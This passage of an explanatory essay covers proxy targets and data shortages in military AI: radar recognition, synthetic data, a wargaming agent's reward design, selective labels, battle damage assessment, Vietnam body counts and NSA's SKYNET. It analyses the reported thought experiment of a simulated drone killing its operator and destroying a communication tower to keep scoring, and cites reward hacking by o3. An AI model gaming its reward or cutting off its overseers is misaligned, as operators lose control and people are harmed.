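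The results also illustrate underspecification. A second network, SARATR-X, was first trained on about 180,000 radar images and also scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicles blanked out, it scored 79.2%, six points more than the first network. Shaya takes this as a sign that it relies more on the background. In the new scenes it scored 16.8%, against the first network's 22.8%. But the civilian collection's creators had tested the same two types of network and found the opposite order. A buyer could not have predicted either result from the MSTAR scores.

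Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Including images from other angles did not help, because they replaced images from the nearest angle.

Filling only some of the gaps could reduce accuracy on the vehicle types whose gaps remained. When the nearest training angle was 45° away for every vehicle type, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had training images from the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network mostly misclassified them as types that had training images from that angle. An army that has images of its own vehicles from every angle but of the enemy's from only one could have the same problem.

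### Why militaries use substitutes

Armed forces seldom get close-up images of enemy vehicles in battle that they can identify with certainty. In December 2022 Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, announced that it had staged the scenes instead. It placed tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers in five areas of its range around Salisbury Plain, in southern England. Its staff drove the vehicles representing the threat and positioned them among harmless vehicles and buildings. Defence companies recorded them with visible-light and infrared sensors, sometimes with the vehicles behind camouflage or material that obscured the view.

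The labels should be accurate because the staff knew which vehicle was which. The varied terrain also makes it harder for a model to rely on a single background. But the images still show Dstl's crews in the English countryside, and an enemy crew may hide or park its vehicles differently. The announcement gives no results for models trained on the images, so it does not show how well such models would work elsewhere. The government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air* describes a later British trial that added five days of recordings of ships, aircraft and ground vehicles at Portland Harbour.

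*Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives other reasons for the shortage. Armed forces build their systems for operations, not for collecting data. For example, a drone that flies high records steep views, which may be little use for training one that flies low. Secrecy makes it hard to share data even with allies. A lot of data also has no labels. In an American survey that Deng cites, only 13% of active-duty personnel said their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

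In an earlier UNIDIR report, *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that the data autonomous systems encounter in use need to match those used in development and testing, and that war makes this hard to guarantee. The environment is harsh and changeable, and enemies may feed a system false data. Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because users can be sure that some will happen without knowing which.

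Soldiers can only look out for mistakes that testing has revealed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example from October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same demonstration, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

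Some failures of autonomous systems can be foreseen, although Holland Michel called them "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR (2021) launched the report. By blanking out the vehicles, Shaya could show, before testing in a new scene, that the background gave away the answer. This kind of check can alert developers to a specific weakness, but it does not measure how much accuracy a system will lose in a particular place.

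### Synthetic images

Synthetic data are examples that a computer generates, for instance by rendering a three-dimensional model of a tank. The contents of each image are specified in advance, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Developers can also produce scenes that are rare in real life. Deng's example is people standing on their roofs during a flood, a scene that a rescue drone should recognise but that appears in few photographs.

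The main risk Deng describes is the "reality gap", the subtle differences between synthetic data and the real world. A model can learn to exploit these differences as shortcuts. If a rendering program gave tanks slightly sharper edges than lorries, a model could separate them by sharpness and fail on real photographs. Deng also warns that too much synthetic data can worsen performance, and that data generated from a biased dataset can amplify the bias.

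Radar developers depend heavily on simulation because a vehicle's image changes with its surroundings and the radar's settings. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) says that nobody could measure every combination. Many simulators calculate how radar waves would bounce off a digital model of the vehicle. According to the paper, a slow, detailed simulator produces realistic images but too few to cover the real variety, while a fast, crude one produces many images that do not resemble real ones. The paper presents its own simulator, Salsa, as the solution to this trade-off.

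Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, report that models trained only on simulated radar data have problems because the simulations do not match measurements perfectly. To compensate, they combine many such models and let them reject vehicles they do not recognise. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes mixing images from two different kinds of simulator, which together might cover more of the variety in real images.

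That paper also compares simulators sensibly, by training models on each one's images and testing them on real images from MSTAR. The weakness is that MSTAR shows ten vehicles in a single grass field. A simulator that does well on this test has matched one collection from the 1990s, and may not match real images taken in a town or a forest.

Synthetic images have a better record as an addition to real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, describes a study that added a large set of simulated military vehicles to a small set of real images. This produced a better detector, and making the simulated images more varied improved it further. The review also recommends synthetic images for testing. Developers can change only the weather or only the terrain and see when a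 detector starts to fail, which is almost impossible with real photographs.

### Simulated combat

In a combat simulator, an agent produces its own training data by fighting thousands of battles. Both the simulator and the reward function are then proxies. Let R_sim be the score that a plan earns in the simulator, R_real the score that the same rules would give it in a real battle, and G its value to the commander. The discrepancy between score and goal has two parts:

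R_sim − G = (R_sim − R_real) + (R_real − G).

The first bracket is the simulator's error and the second is the reward function's. As in regressional failure, training for a high R_sim also selects for large errors of both kinds.

*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes an agent that the consultancy Frazer-Nash built as part of a Dstl project. The agent is a prototype decision support system, meaning software that analyses information or proposes options to a human who decides. It plays the enemy, the Red Force, and looks for ways to win, so that a Blue Force commander can see how Red might respond to a plan.

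In the best-known result, Red's aircraft had to stop Blue's armour from capturing two bridges. The researchers trained the agent for 17,587 episodes, each a simulated battle of up to an hour, and then ran 200 test battles. Red won 91% of them, compared with 27% when it used a plan set by a human user.

To win, Red had to destroy all of Blue's armoured units before they captured the bridges. The agent's units earned a point for each Blue unit they destroyed and another if all the armour was gone, with a small penalty for taking time. The reward function had no separate penalty for losing Red aircraft, although only surviving units received the final point. The researchers acknowledge that a real commander might not accept the risks the agent took.

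With 200 battles, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the agent's true win rate in this simulator is probably between 87% and 95%. That range does not measure how the agent would perform in real operations. The researchers used the simpler of their two simulators, in which every aircraft, weapon and sensor was generic. It left out morale, fatigue, experience, maintenance and fuel. Blue did not learn from its defeats, though the researchers suggested training a Blue agent in future work. The 27% is also a weak comparison, because it comes from a preset plan rather than from experienced officers who could adapt during the battle.

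One of the agent's tactics depended on a single number in the simulation, the maximum range of Blue's air defences. The agent learned to hold its aircraft at that range until they could all attack at once. If the real missiles reached 5% further than the simulated ones, the waiting aircraft would be within range.

The researchers' other scenario used a more detailed commercial simulator, with units modelled on real ones. Red defended a stretch of coast against a Blue force that followed a fixed plan, and won 85% of the time. Here the reward function gave 0.5 points for a move and 5 for an attack. A victory earned 100 points plus one for each time step left. An agent with ammunition left could therefore have gained by delaying its victory, since each extra attack earned five points and each step of delay lost only one. The paper does not report that this happened.

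The tool is better suited to finding dangers than to predicting what an enemy will do. A real enemy might not use a winning plan because the plan is too risky, contradicts the enemy's doctrine or never occurred to anyone. A Blue commander can still benefit from seeing an unexpected attack, as long as someone checks that it would work outside the simulator.

Better rewards would remove only part of the discrepancy. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Airbus and German military staff, warns that units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect their objectives and their own casualties. The researchers let an operator state the objective in words and trained the agent with a different reward for each objective. This can bring R_real closer to G, but it doesn't reduce the difference between R_sim and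 R_real.

### Why physics is easier to simulate than decisions

Engineers can test a simulation of a missile or a vehicle against the real thing. Suppose a simulator predicts that a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second, and slowing by 5 metres per second every second, will stop after 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the real lorry takes 44 metres on a track, the engineers can correct the braking figure and try again on wet ground or with a heavier load. The same physical laws apply to the lorry in war as on the track. Deng makes a similar point with weighted dice, which a computer can simulate from known physics without any recorded throws.

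Physics can be hard to simulate accurately, as with the radar simulators, but engineers can find the errors by taking measurements. Simulated human decisions are harder to check, because nobody can repeat a battle or a crisis to see how often a surrounded unit surrenders or a government backs down. Real outcomes are scarce, and people who remember the last conflict may behave differently in the next. Exercises help with some questions, such as how long a crew takes to reload, but the participants know they aren't under real attack.

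A single simulation can mix assumptions based on test data with assumptions based on judgement. A missile's range may come from hundreds of test firings, while the enemy's decision to keep advancing under fire may come from one designer's judgement. The win rate combines them in a single number, which is only as reliable as the assumptions that affect it most.

### The drone that was said to have attacked its operator

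In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In it, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. The drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

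The society published a summary of the talk, and news organisations around the world reported the story as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The reasoning behind the story is sound, though limited. Suppose there are ten sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on four. An obedient drone scores 6, and a drone that nobody can stop scores 10. If the drone loses 5 points for killing the operator, doing so and then destroying every site scores only 5, so obedience scores higher. But if there is no penalty for destroying the tower, the drone can destroy it and still score 10.

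This result follows from the assumptions. Someone would have to build a simulator with an operator and a tower, and let the drone attack both and keep earning points after the orders stopped. The drone would also have to discover during training that attacking them earned it more points. Frazer-Nash's agent could not have done so, because its simulator had no human operator. Designers can use a thought experiment to spot problems with a reward function, but it cannot show how often trained agents behave this way, or whether any has. METR's tests of o3 are evidence of reward hacking because METR ran a real model and recorded what it did.

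## Why inputs and outcomes are hard to match in defence

To train a model on the goal itself, developers need records that pair what a system saw with what turned out to be true. An online shop collects these pairs automatically, because it records what it showed each customer and what the customer bought. The air base has years of camera footage, but hardly any of it is matched to a record of whether the driver was hostile. Money or better software would remove only some of the obstacles to collecting such pairs.

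### Hostile vehicles are rare

Suppose that one vehicle in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of hostile vehicles and 99% of harmless ones. Among a million vehicles, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless vehicles, which is 9,999. It therefore raises about 100 false alarms for each true one.

Whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on what the guards do with flagged vehicles. If 200 vehicles pass each day, the detector flags about two, and checking two drivers' papers is easy. If the guards opened fire on flagged vehicles, about 99 in every 100 they hit would be harmless. To produce only one false alarm for every correct one, the detector would have to classify about 99.99% of harmless vehicles correctly.

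Rarity also makes overall accuracy useless as a test score, since software that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. The contractor instead needs to measure the share of hostile vehicles that the detector catches. At 200 vehicles a day, a hostile one appears every 50 days on average, so collecting ten would take about 500 days. Even if the detector caught all ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, because a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten.

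### Few cases and noisy measurements

A headquarters that studies whole operations has fewer cases still. Suppose it has records of 30 past operations and wants to know whether some planning score goes with success. Chance alone produces a correlation in any small sample. The smallest one that passes the usual 5% test is

t/√(t² + n − 2),

where n is the number of cases and t, which comes from a statistical table, is 2.05 for 30 cases. The result is about 0.36, and the headquarters cannot tell anything smaller from zero. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 30 operations would miss it nearly two times in three. The opposite mistake is just as easy. Staff who try 20 unrelated scores, none of which predicts anything, have a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

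Noise makes this worse. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not error. Random errors widen the spread of both measures without making them move together, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.25. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the headquarters would need data from 123 operations, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable. Collecting more data is the normal remedy for random error, but a headquarters can't run 94 more operations for that purpose.

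Datasets on wars and crises are also small. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a British and American report on predicting such events, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found that most contain dozens or hundreds of cases at best, far fewer than the tens of thousands they would like.

### Outcomes that come late and have many causes

Suppose planners bomb a bridge to delay an offensive, and the offensive starts three weeks late. The bombing may have caused the delay, but so may rain, a fuel shortage or a quarrel between generals. The three-week delay is therefore a poor label for the bombing's effect, even if it is recorded accurately. To separate the causes, analysts would need similar cases in which the bridge was left standing, and they may have none. Testing software against such outcomes has the same problem, because software that recommended the bombing could get credit for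 a delay caused by rain.

Waiting for outcomes also makes the data old. If it takes a year to learn whether an operation served its purpose, and the enemy changes its methods every six months, every completed pair of input and outcome describes methods the enemy has already dropped.

Sometimes the decisive cause is too small for anyone to have recorded in advance. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of the fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. They think software could help analysts track the conditions that make a country unstable, but would struggle to predict when violence will begin.

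### Facts that nobody observes

Guards at a military base want to know what a driver intends. A driver who turns round at the gate may have been scouting the base or may have been lost. A search doesn't always show which, because a rifle in the boot could belong to a farmer. A political leader's intention may not exist yet when analysts try to predict it, since some decisions are impulsive.

Whether someone is a lawful target is partly a legal question. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Holland Michel, insists that people must make that judgement and that technical indicators cannot replace it. Two competent lawyers can reach different answers from the same facts. A correct answer can also become wrong, because under the law of war a civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part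 in the fighting. A better sensor would not supply a training label in such cases.

When developers can't match an input to its outcome, they usually use an analyst's opinion as the label. If the analysts are wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect model would score 90% against their labels, while a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. Adding a second analyst helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two analysts who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and whose errors are unrelated, agree on 82% of cases. But if both trust the same bad informant, they can make the same mistakes and agree on every case.

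### An enemy who interferes with the data

*War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, contrasts military data with medical data. Patients have little reason to corrupt their medical records because they usually want the same thing as the hospital, but an enemy has strong reasons to corrupt military data, in peacetime as well as in war. The enemy can publish a misleading doctrine, train with camouflage it does not plan to use, or plant false data.

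In one of his examples, an attacker slowly jams the defender's radars by gradually raising the background noise they pick up in the weeks before an air raid. The radars' detection threshold rises with the noise, so aircraft can get closer before the radars report them. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a sixteenfold rise in both the noise and the threshold halves the range at which a radar first detects an aircraft. A model trained on recordings from those weeks would also learn to treat the higher noise as normal.

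Adversaries who hide distort the data even when nobody plants anything false. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that some adversaries avoid collection better than others, so the data over-represent those who are bad at it. Suppose careless attackers make up 30% of all attackers but 90% of the recorded ones. A detector that catches 95% of careless attackers and 20% of careful ones would catch 87.5% of the recorded attackers but only 42.5% of all attackers.

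Attackers who see which vehicles the guards stop will switch to others, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The ICRC warns that deliberately unpredictable behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete. A model would still score well in a test on last year's footage, because that footage was recorded before the attackers changed vehicles.

### Records that exist but cannot be joined

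Armed forces produce enormous amounts of data, but little of it reaches a training set, for reasons Vasankari describes. Many military systems have no connection to the internet, and getting data out of them is laborious. Some forces prefer to keep records scattered, so that a spy who steals one part cannot see the whole. Operators often use a sensor reading once and discard it. When they keep it, the system may have nowhere to record what they concluded from it, so the input has no matching outcome.

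Moderate losses of records can combine to leave few usable pairs. Suppose the base keeps the footage of 60% of searched vehicles and the search report for 40%, and the date and number plate match in half of the surviving pairs. If these losses are unrelated, 1,000 searches leave 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 120 usable pairs.

In an earlier study of the Finnish Navy (2022), Vasankari found that colleagues welcomed his requests for data, but he could use very little of what they had. He blamed archiving habits, scattered databases and security classification.

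The United States has similar trouble with data about its own forces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe a planner who needs four missiles delivered to one target. The planning software finds two pilots and two available aircraft that can carry two missiles each. The pilots' squadron may have the only record of whether they are qualified to use that missile, so somebody has to ask. A Pentagon review had called for common data standards twenty years earlier. Since then, the forces have become much better at sharing unit locations, but not facts like these.

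Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that access to data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. In both of their cases, ammunition supply and air mission planning, somebody in the force knows the truth, so orders and money could fix much of the access problem. But better record-keeping would not recover the intentions of a driver whom nobody questioned.

### Outcomes recorded only where someone acted

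The term "selective labels", which came up earlier with judges and bail, comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The problem arises at the air base if guards search only the vehicles that the software flags. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 vehicles that pass are hostile. The software flags 2,000, mostly lorries that sit low on their wheels, and the guards find that eight of them are hostile. The other 12 hostile vehicles are taxis, which the software does not flag.

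| | Vehicles | Actually hostile | Hostile according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 2,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Waved through | 198,000 | 12 | 0 |

The software missed 60% of the hostile vehicles, although according to the records it caught them all. Its flags also look impressive because one in 250 searched vehicles was hostile, forty times the rate in the traffic as a whole.

The contractor retrains the model on the new records. If unsearched vehicles count as harmless, the data contain 12 false labels, all of which train the model to treat taxis as safe. If the contractor leaves unsearched vehicles out, the model has no labelled taxis and must extrapolate from lorries. In both cases the model will probably keep flagging lorries, and the next set of records will have the same gap. An attack on the gate would expose a miss, but people might never find out about a taxi whose passengers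 only photographed the fence.

Developers can at least avoid the false labels by recording who was searched. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* (2021), which tries to predict crime from police stops, uses one entry for whether officers searched a driver and another for the result. Without the first entry, a driver who was searched and found to have nothing would look the same as one who was never searched.

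Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on checked cases alone can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. In their example, the true answer is "yes" for every case. Nine in ten cases are type A and the rest are type B. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from zero to a fixed limit. Its estimated chance of a "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(θ)) for type A and 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) for type B, so raising one estimate lowers the other.

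Training on all the outcomes sets θ to zero, which gives both types a 50% chance of "yes". But suppose θ starts slightly above zero, and people check only the cases that the model gives at least a 50% chance. Those are all type B, and all of them turn out to be "yes". Retraining on these correctly labelled cases pushes θ to its limit in a single round. If the limit is 5, the model now gives type B a 99.3% chance and type A a 0.7% chance, although every type A case is still a "yes".

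The example is deliberately simplified. A model that estimated the two types separately could avoid this error. But it would still have no outcomes for type A, so it would have no data to correct a wrong estimate for that type.

Such gaps also limit what a test can show. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted software to approve small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid, but when it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

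The same reasoning gives limits for the air base. Suppose new software would flag 500 vehicles from the archive. The guards searched 300 of these at the time, found three hostile ones, and let the other 200 through unsearched. Between 3 and 203 of the 500 are therefore hostile. The upper figure is implausible at a base where one vehicle in 10,000 is hostile, but rejecting it requires an assumption about the vehicles that no one searched. The method from Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, produces limits of this sort, and they get wider as the unchecked group grows.

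Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person might have checked a case that another left unchecked. If some guards are suspicious of taxis, their searches provide information about the taxis that other guards ignored. This fails if all the guards follow the same software. Random searches would avoid that problem, but guards at this base would have to search 10,000 vehicles, on average, to find one hostile one.

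Acting can also make an outcome impossible to observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' choice of treatment determines whether anyone can observe a recovery. For patients whose outcomes are uncertain, the paper relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened. A strike on a vehicle creates the same difficulty, because nobody can then find out where the driver was going.

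### What battle damage assessment can supply

Armed forces do check the results of their attacks. Battle damage assessment is the estimate, made after an attack, of what the attack did. American doctrine separates physical damage, loss of function and the effect on the wider system to which the target belonged. For a strike on a building that houses an air-defence radar, the questions might look like this:

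| Question | Typical evidence | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the weapon damage the building? | Images from before and after | Damage inside, or whether the target was a decoy |
| Does the radar still work? | Whether it still transmits | Whether the crew switched it off on purpose |
| Is the enemy's air defence weaker? | How it performs in later raids | Whether something else weakened it |

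Answers further down the table are more useful to a commander but harder to establish. Physical damage is often a good label for a model that predicts what a given weapon does to a given structure. The last question is difficult because, as before, outcomes appear late and have many causes.

A damage assessment can be accurate enough for a commander but not for training a model. Suppose aircraft hit 100 vehicles and destroy 70. The assessors recognise 90% of the destroyed vehicles and mistake 20% of the survivors for wrecks. They report 63 + 6 = 69 destroyed, only one fewer than the true total. But seven wrecks and six survivors are mislabelled, so 13 of the 100 strikes are paired with the wrong outcome. The errors may not be random either. A burnt-out vehicle is easy to recognise from the air, while one disabled by small fragments can look intact. A model that learned to choose weapons from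 such labels would tend to favour weapons that leave visible damage.

The number of targets adds to the pressure on analysts. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). If an analyst needed two hours to assess each one, the work would occupy 13 people for a year. Planning for each day's air missions starts 72 hours ahead, and assessment runs continuously alongside it, so planners often have to use a first estimate. That estimate becomes a bad label if nobody corrects it when better evidence arrives.

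Even a perfect assessment could establish that a car burned but not whether the driver was hostile, which matters most for choosing targets. A strike on the wrong car can therefore go into the records as a success. The assessment also covers only the targets that someone attacked, so it has the same gap as the guards' searches.

### Predictions about machines and predictions about people

Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to treat a prediction differently depending on whether it rests on well-understood physical laws. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land. Weather also follows physical laws, and instruments have measured it for a long time, but forecasts are reliable for only about a week ahead. Uprisings follow no such laws, people reveal their opinions only indirectly, through what they say and do, and there are hundreds of recorded cases at most.

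CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published a version of the paper in 2025, says that for predictions about human interactions, "we lack accurate models and directly observed data". The 2024 paper cites a review which found that few models of battles or campaigns have ever been adequately validated unless they were based on physics.

No amount of data would remove all of the uncertainty. Flipping a fair coin many times shows that heads comes up about half the time, but it does not help predict the next flip. Probasco and colleagues think an enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way.

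They suggest that instead of forecasting "a 90% chance of an uprising", software should report that unrest followed in 90% of earlier cases with the same warning signs. This is more honest, and adding the number of cases would make it better. If there were only ten cases and unrest followed in nine, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The division between physics and people is a good first guide, but it works largely because of differences in how often outcomes can be observed. Elections depend entirely on human decisions, yet Balakrishnan and colleagues report that some experts were fairly optimistic about forecasting them, because elections have polls, past results and a clear outcome on a known date. A new enemy missile obeys the laws of physics, but its performance can remain unknown until someone observes a launch.

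Inputs and outcomes are easier to match in maintenance, where sensors can record outcomes automatically. *Challenges around socio-technical AI Systems in Defence* (Meers, 2020) describes software that the Royal Navy installed on HMS Defender, a Type 45 destroyer with more than 4,500 sensors on its systems. The software forecasts the sensors' readings and flags unusual ones, which may mean that a part is wearing out or that the sensor itself has failed.

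The label for each forecast is the next reading. If every sensor took one reading a minute, the ship would produce about 6.5 million input-output pairs a day. When a pump fails, the crew notice, and they know which sensors were attached to it. The pump's readings are not intended to deceive anyone.

An unusual reading is still a proxy for a coming failure, and failures are rare. If each sensor had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the crew would get about 45 false alarms a day. Selective labels are a problem here too, because an engineer who replaces a part after a warning never sees whether it would have failed. But the engineer can take the old part to a workshop and measure the wear. Meers reports that the software was in use on the ship but doesn't report how many failures it caught. The Navy could find that out from its repair records, but the air base has no such records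 for the taxis it let through.

### Whether newer models will overcome the shortage

Some people expect more capable AI to make these obstacles matter less. In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no system that could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy. But they thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks, could change this. Some experts expected such AI within two or three years. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the finding about existing systems is already old.

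The optimists have good arguments. A model trained on a wide range of text about wars, politics and engineering needs fewer examples of each new task than one trained from scratch. It can also extract facts from slides and spreadsheets, which would help with scattered records. A better detector also reduces false alarms. At the air base, raising accuracy on harmless vehicles from 99% to 99.99% removes about 99 of every 100 false alarms.

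The early successes that the report mentions are hard to judge. One company's software reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but a single correct warning is weak evidence unless we know how many false warnings of invasion the software also gave. The record of Raven Sentry, an American military tool that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, is more informative because the attacks were frequent enough for analysts to compare many predictions with events. Predicting such attacks is also easier than predicting the start of a war.

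Better models help much less with testing. Suppose human analysts are right about 70% of crises and a new model is right about 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a ministry would need about 150 crises with known outcomes. It could not simply use past crises, because a model trained on text about the invasion of Ukraine, for example, could give the correct outcome without forecasting it. The ministry could test the model on thousands of new questions about elections, prices and treaties. Good results would be evidence of forecasting skill, but they would still be a proxy for performance on the few questions about war, where the other side may be trying to mislead the forecaster. Results from simulated wars have the same limitation.

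Vasankari argues that data, computing power and expertise now limit military AI more than algorithms do. He draws on six studies that he carried out alone or with colleagues, including one in which models failed to interpret sonar images because the sensor data were poor. He proposes treating data as a military capability with its own people, rules and equipment, and letting operators record their judgements as they work. Balakrishnan and colleagues are more hopeful about the models, but they also want governments to start by collecting and labelling data, and to attempt a large simulation of conflict only later. Both plans would add many pairs of inputs and outcomes that are now lost because somebody knew the outcome but didn't record it. Developers would still have to train on a proxy when nobody learned the outcome, for example because nobody established an intention or searched a vehicle.

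## Proxy targets in military use, from body counts to targeting software

Long before they had software to train, armed forces needed proxies for outcomes they could not observe. In the Second World War, American commanders could follow their progress on a map, because taking ground brought them closer to defeating Germany. South Vietnam had no front line, and *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how the officers who arrived there from 1965 struggled to find another way to tell whether they were winning.

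### The body count in Vietnam

The American goal was to keep South Vietnam's government from falling to the communists. In February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, several aims for the year. They wanted more people to live in secure areas and the enemy to have fewer safe bases. They also wanted Westmoreland's forces to kill or disable enemy troops as fast as the enemy could replace them. Westmoreland thought this had to come first, and his headquarters used the number of bodies counted after a fight as its main evidence of success. The Army also tried to assess village security and the training of South Vietnamese units, and Daddis warns against the common belief that it measured only body counts.

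Even an accurate body count would have been a poor guide, because it leaves out the troops the enemy gains. An army of 250,000 that loses 80,000 soldiers in a year and gains 90,000 is growing. Westmoreland's headquarters also needed to know how many troops the enemy had, and its figures for that were worse. Moïse recounts in *The War in Numbers* that in 1967 even the lowest defensible estimates were well over 400,000, when the official total was 297,000. Senior officers feared how the press would react to an increase, and they dropped the part-time militias and political organisers from the total, which fell to 235,852. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive in January 1968, the official list showed 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South. By July, headquarters had revised the January figure to 93,501.

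Headquarters put heavy pressure on officers to report high body counts, and those who reported low ones could be denied promotion. Some officers included civilians caught in the crossfire, and others invented numbers. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled superiors telling him over the radio to make up a number. By 1967, headquarters was also adding 35 losses for every 100 reported dead, to allow for soldiers who later died of their wounds or were permanently disabled, so 100 invented bodies added 135 to the total of enemy losses.

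The best-known evidence of inflation is a survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist. In 1974 he sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports that 64% of them completed it. Of these, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American or allied death, a misleading measure of progress. Even if every non-respondent had disagreed, 39% of the generals asked would still have said the counts were often inflated. One respondent, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders sent false reports to avoid losing their posts. The survey is good evidence of what the generals believed, but it does not show how large the inflation was.

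The national total may have been more accurate than the reports that went into it. Moïse thinks the enemy deaths that nobody could count, such as those from distant bombing or disease, at least roughly balanced the false claims. An article in War on the Rocks puts the error at no more than 15% or 20%. It argues that the real fault was the strategy, which depended on killing soldiers faster than North Vietnam could, or would, send them.

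Even a roughly correct total body count is a problem if errors in it affect who gets promoted. Major General Julian Ewell's Ninth Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead in Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. The division lost 267 of its own soldiers and captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 deaths it claimed. Turse (2008), in *A My Lai a Month*, found letters in the US National Archives from a sergeant who said that commanders' demands for a high count had led soldiers to kill large numbers of civilians. The sergeant said that the unit's policy was to shoot anyone who ran, and that helicopters hovered over farmers until they ran.

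Running was therefore a second proxy, and a very bad one, because frightened farmers run as readily as guerrillas. An American adviser in the Delta wrote that on similar helicopter missions, if 8% of an area's people were guerrillas, about 8% of the dead were too. If he was right, the crews picked out guerrillas no better than chance.

Ewell's chief of staff, Ira Hunt, denied that the emphasis on body counts led to mass killing, and American headquarters said that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. But one officer who analysed the division found that one of its ten battalions had captured 40% of the weapons, six times the average for the other nine. A shortage of enemy weapons does not easily explain this difference, although the battalions may have faced different opponents. Nobody made a reliable count, but an American official told Newsweek reporters that as many as 5,000 of the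 dead were civilians.

The body count was a poor guide to the war because it was a weak proxy, but the killing of civilians to raise the count resulted mainly from pressure. Human review could have limited the damage, but the officers who reported the figures gained from them, and the Army closed its inquiry into the sergeant's letters in 1971 with no record that anyone had contacted him.

A count can also divert effort even when nobody falsifies it. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. Moïse cites a Vietnamese naval officer who said that the patrols then went where fishing boats were densest, so that they could search many quickly, instead of where they were more likely to find the enemy.

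### SKYNET and the seven couriers

By 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was using machine learning to look for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The proxy for being a courier was how closely a phone's records resembled those of known couriers. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of secret slides that the news site The Intercept published in 2015, shows how the agency tested the idea on about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The records showed where each phone had been and how its owner used it, but not what anyone said. The agency turned them into 80 measurements for each phone.

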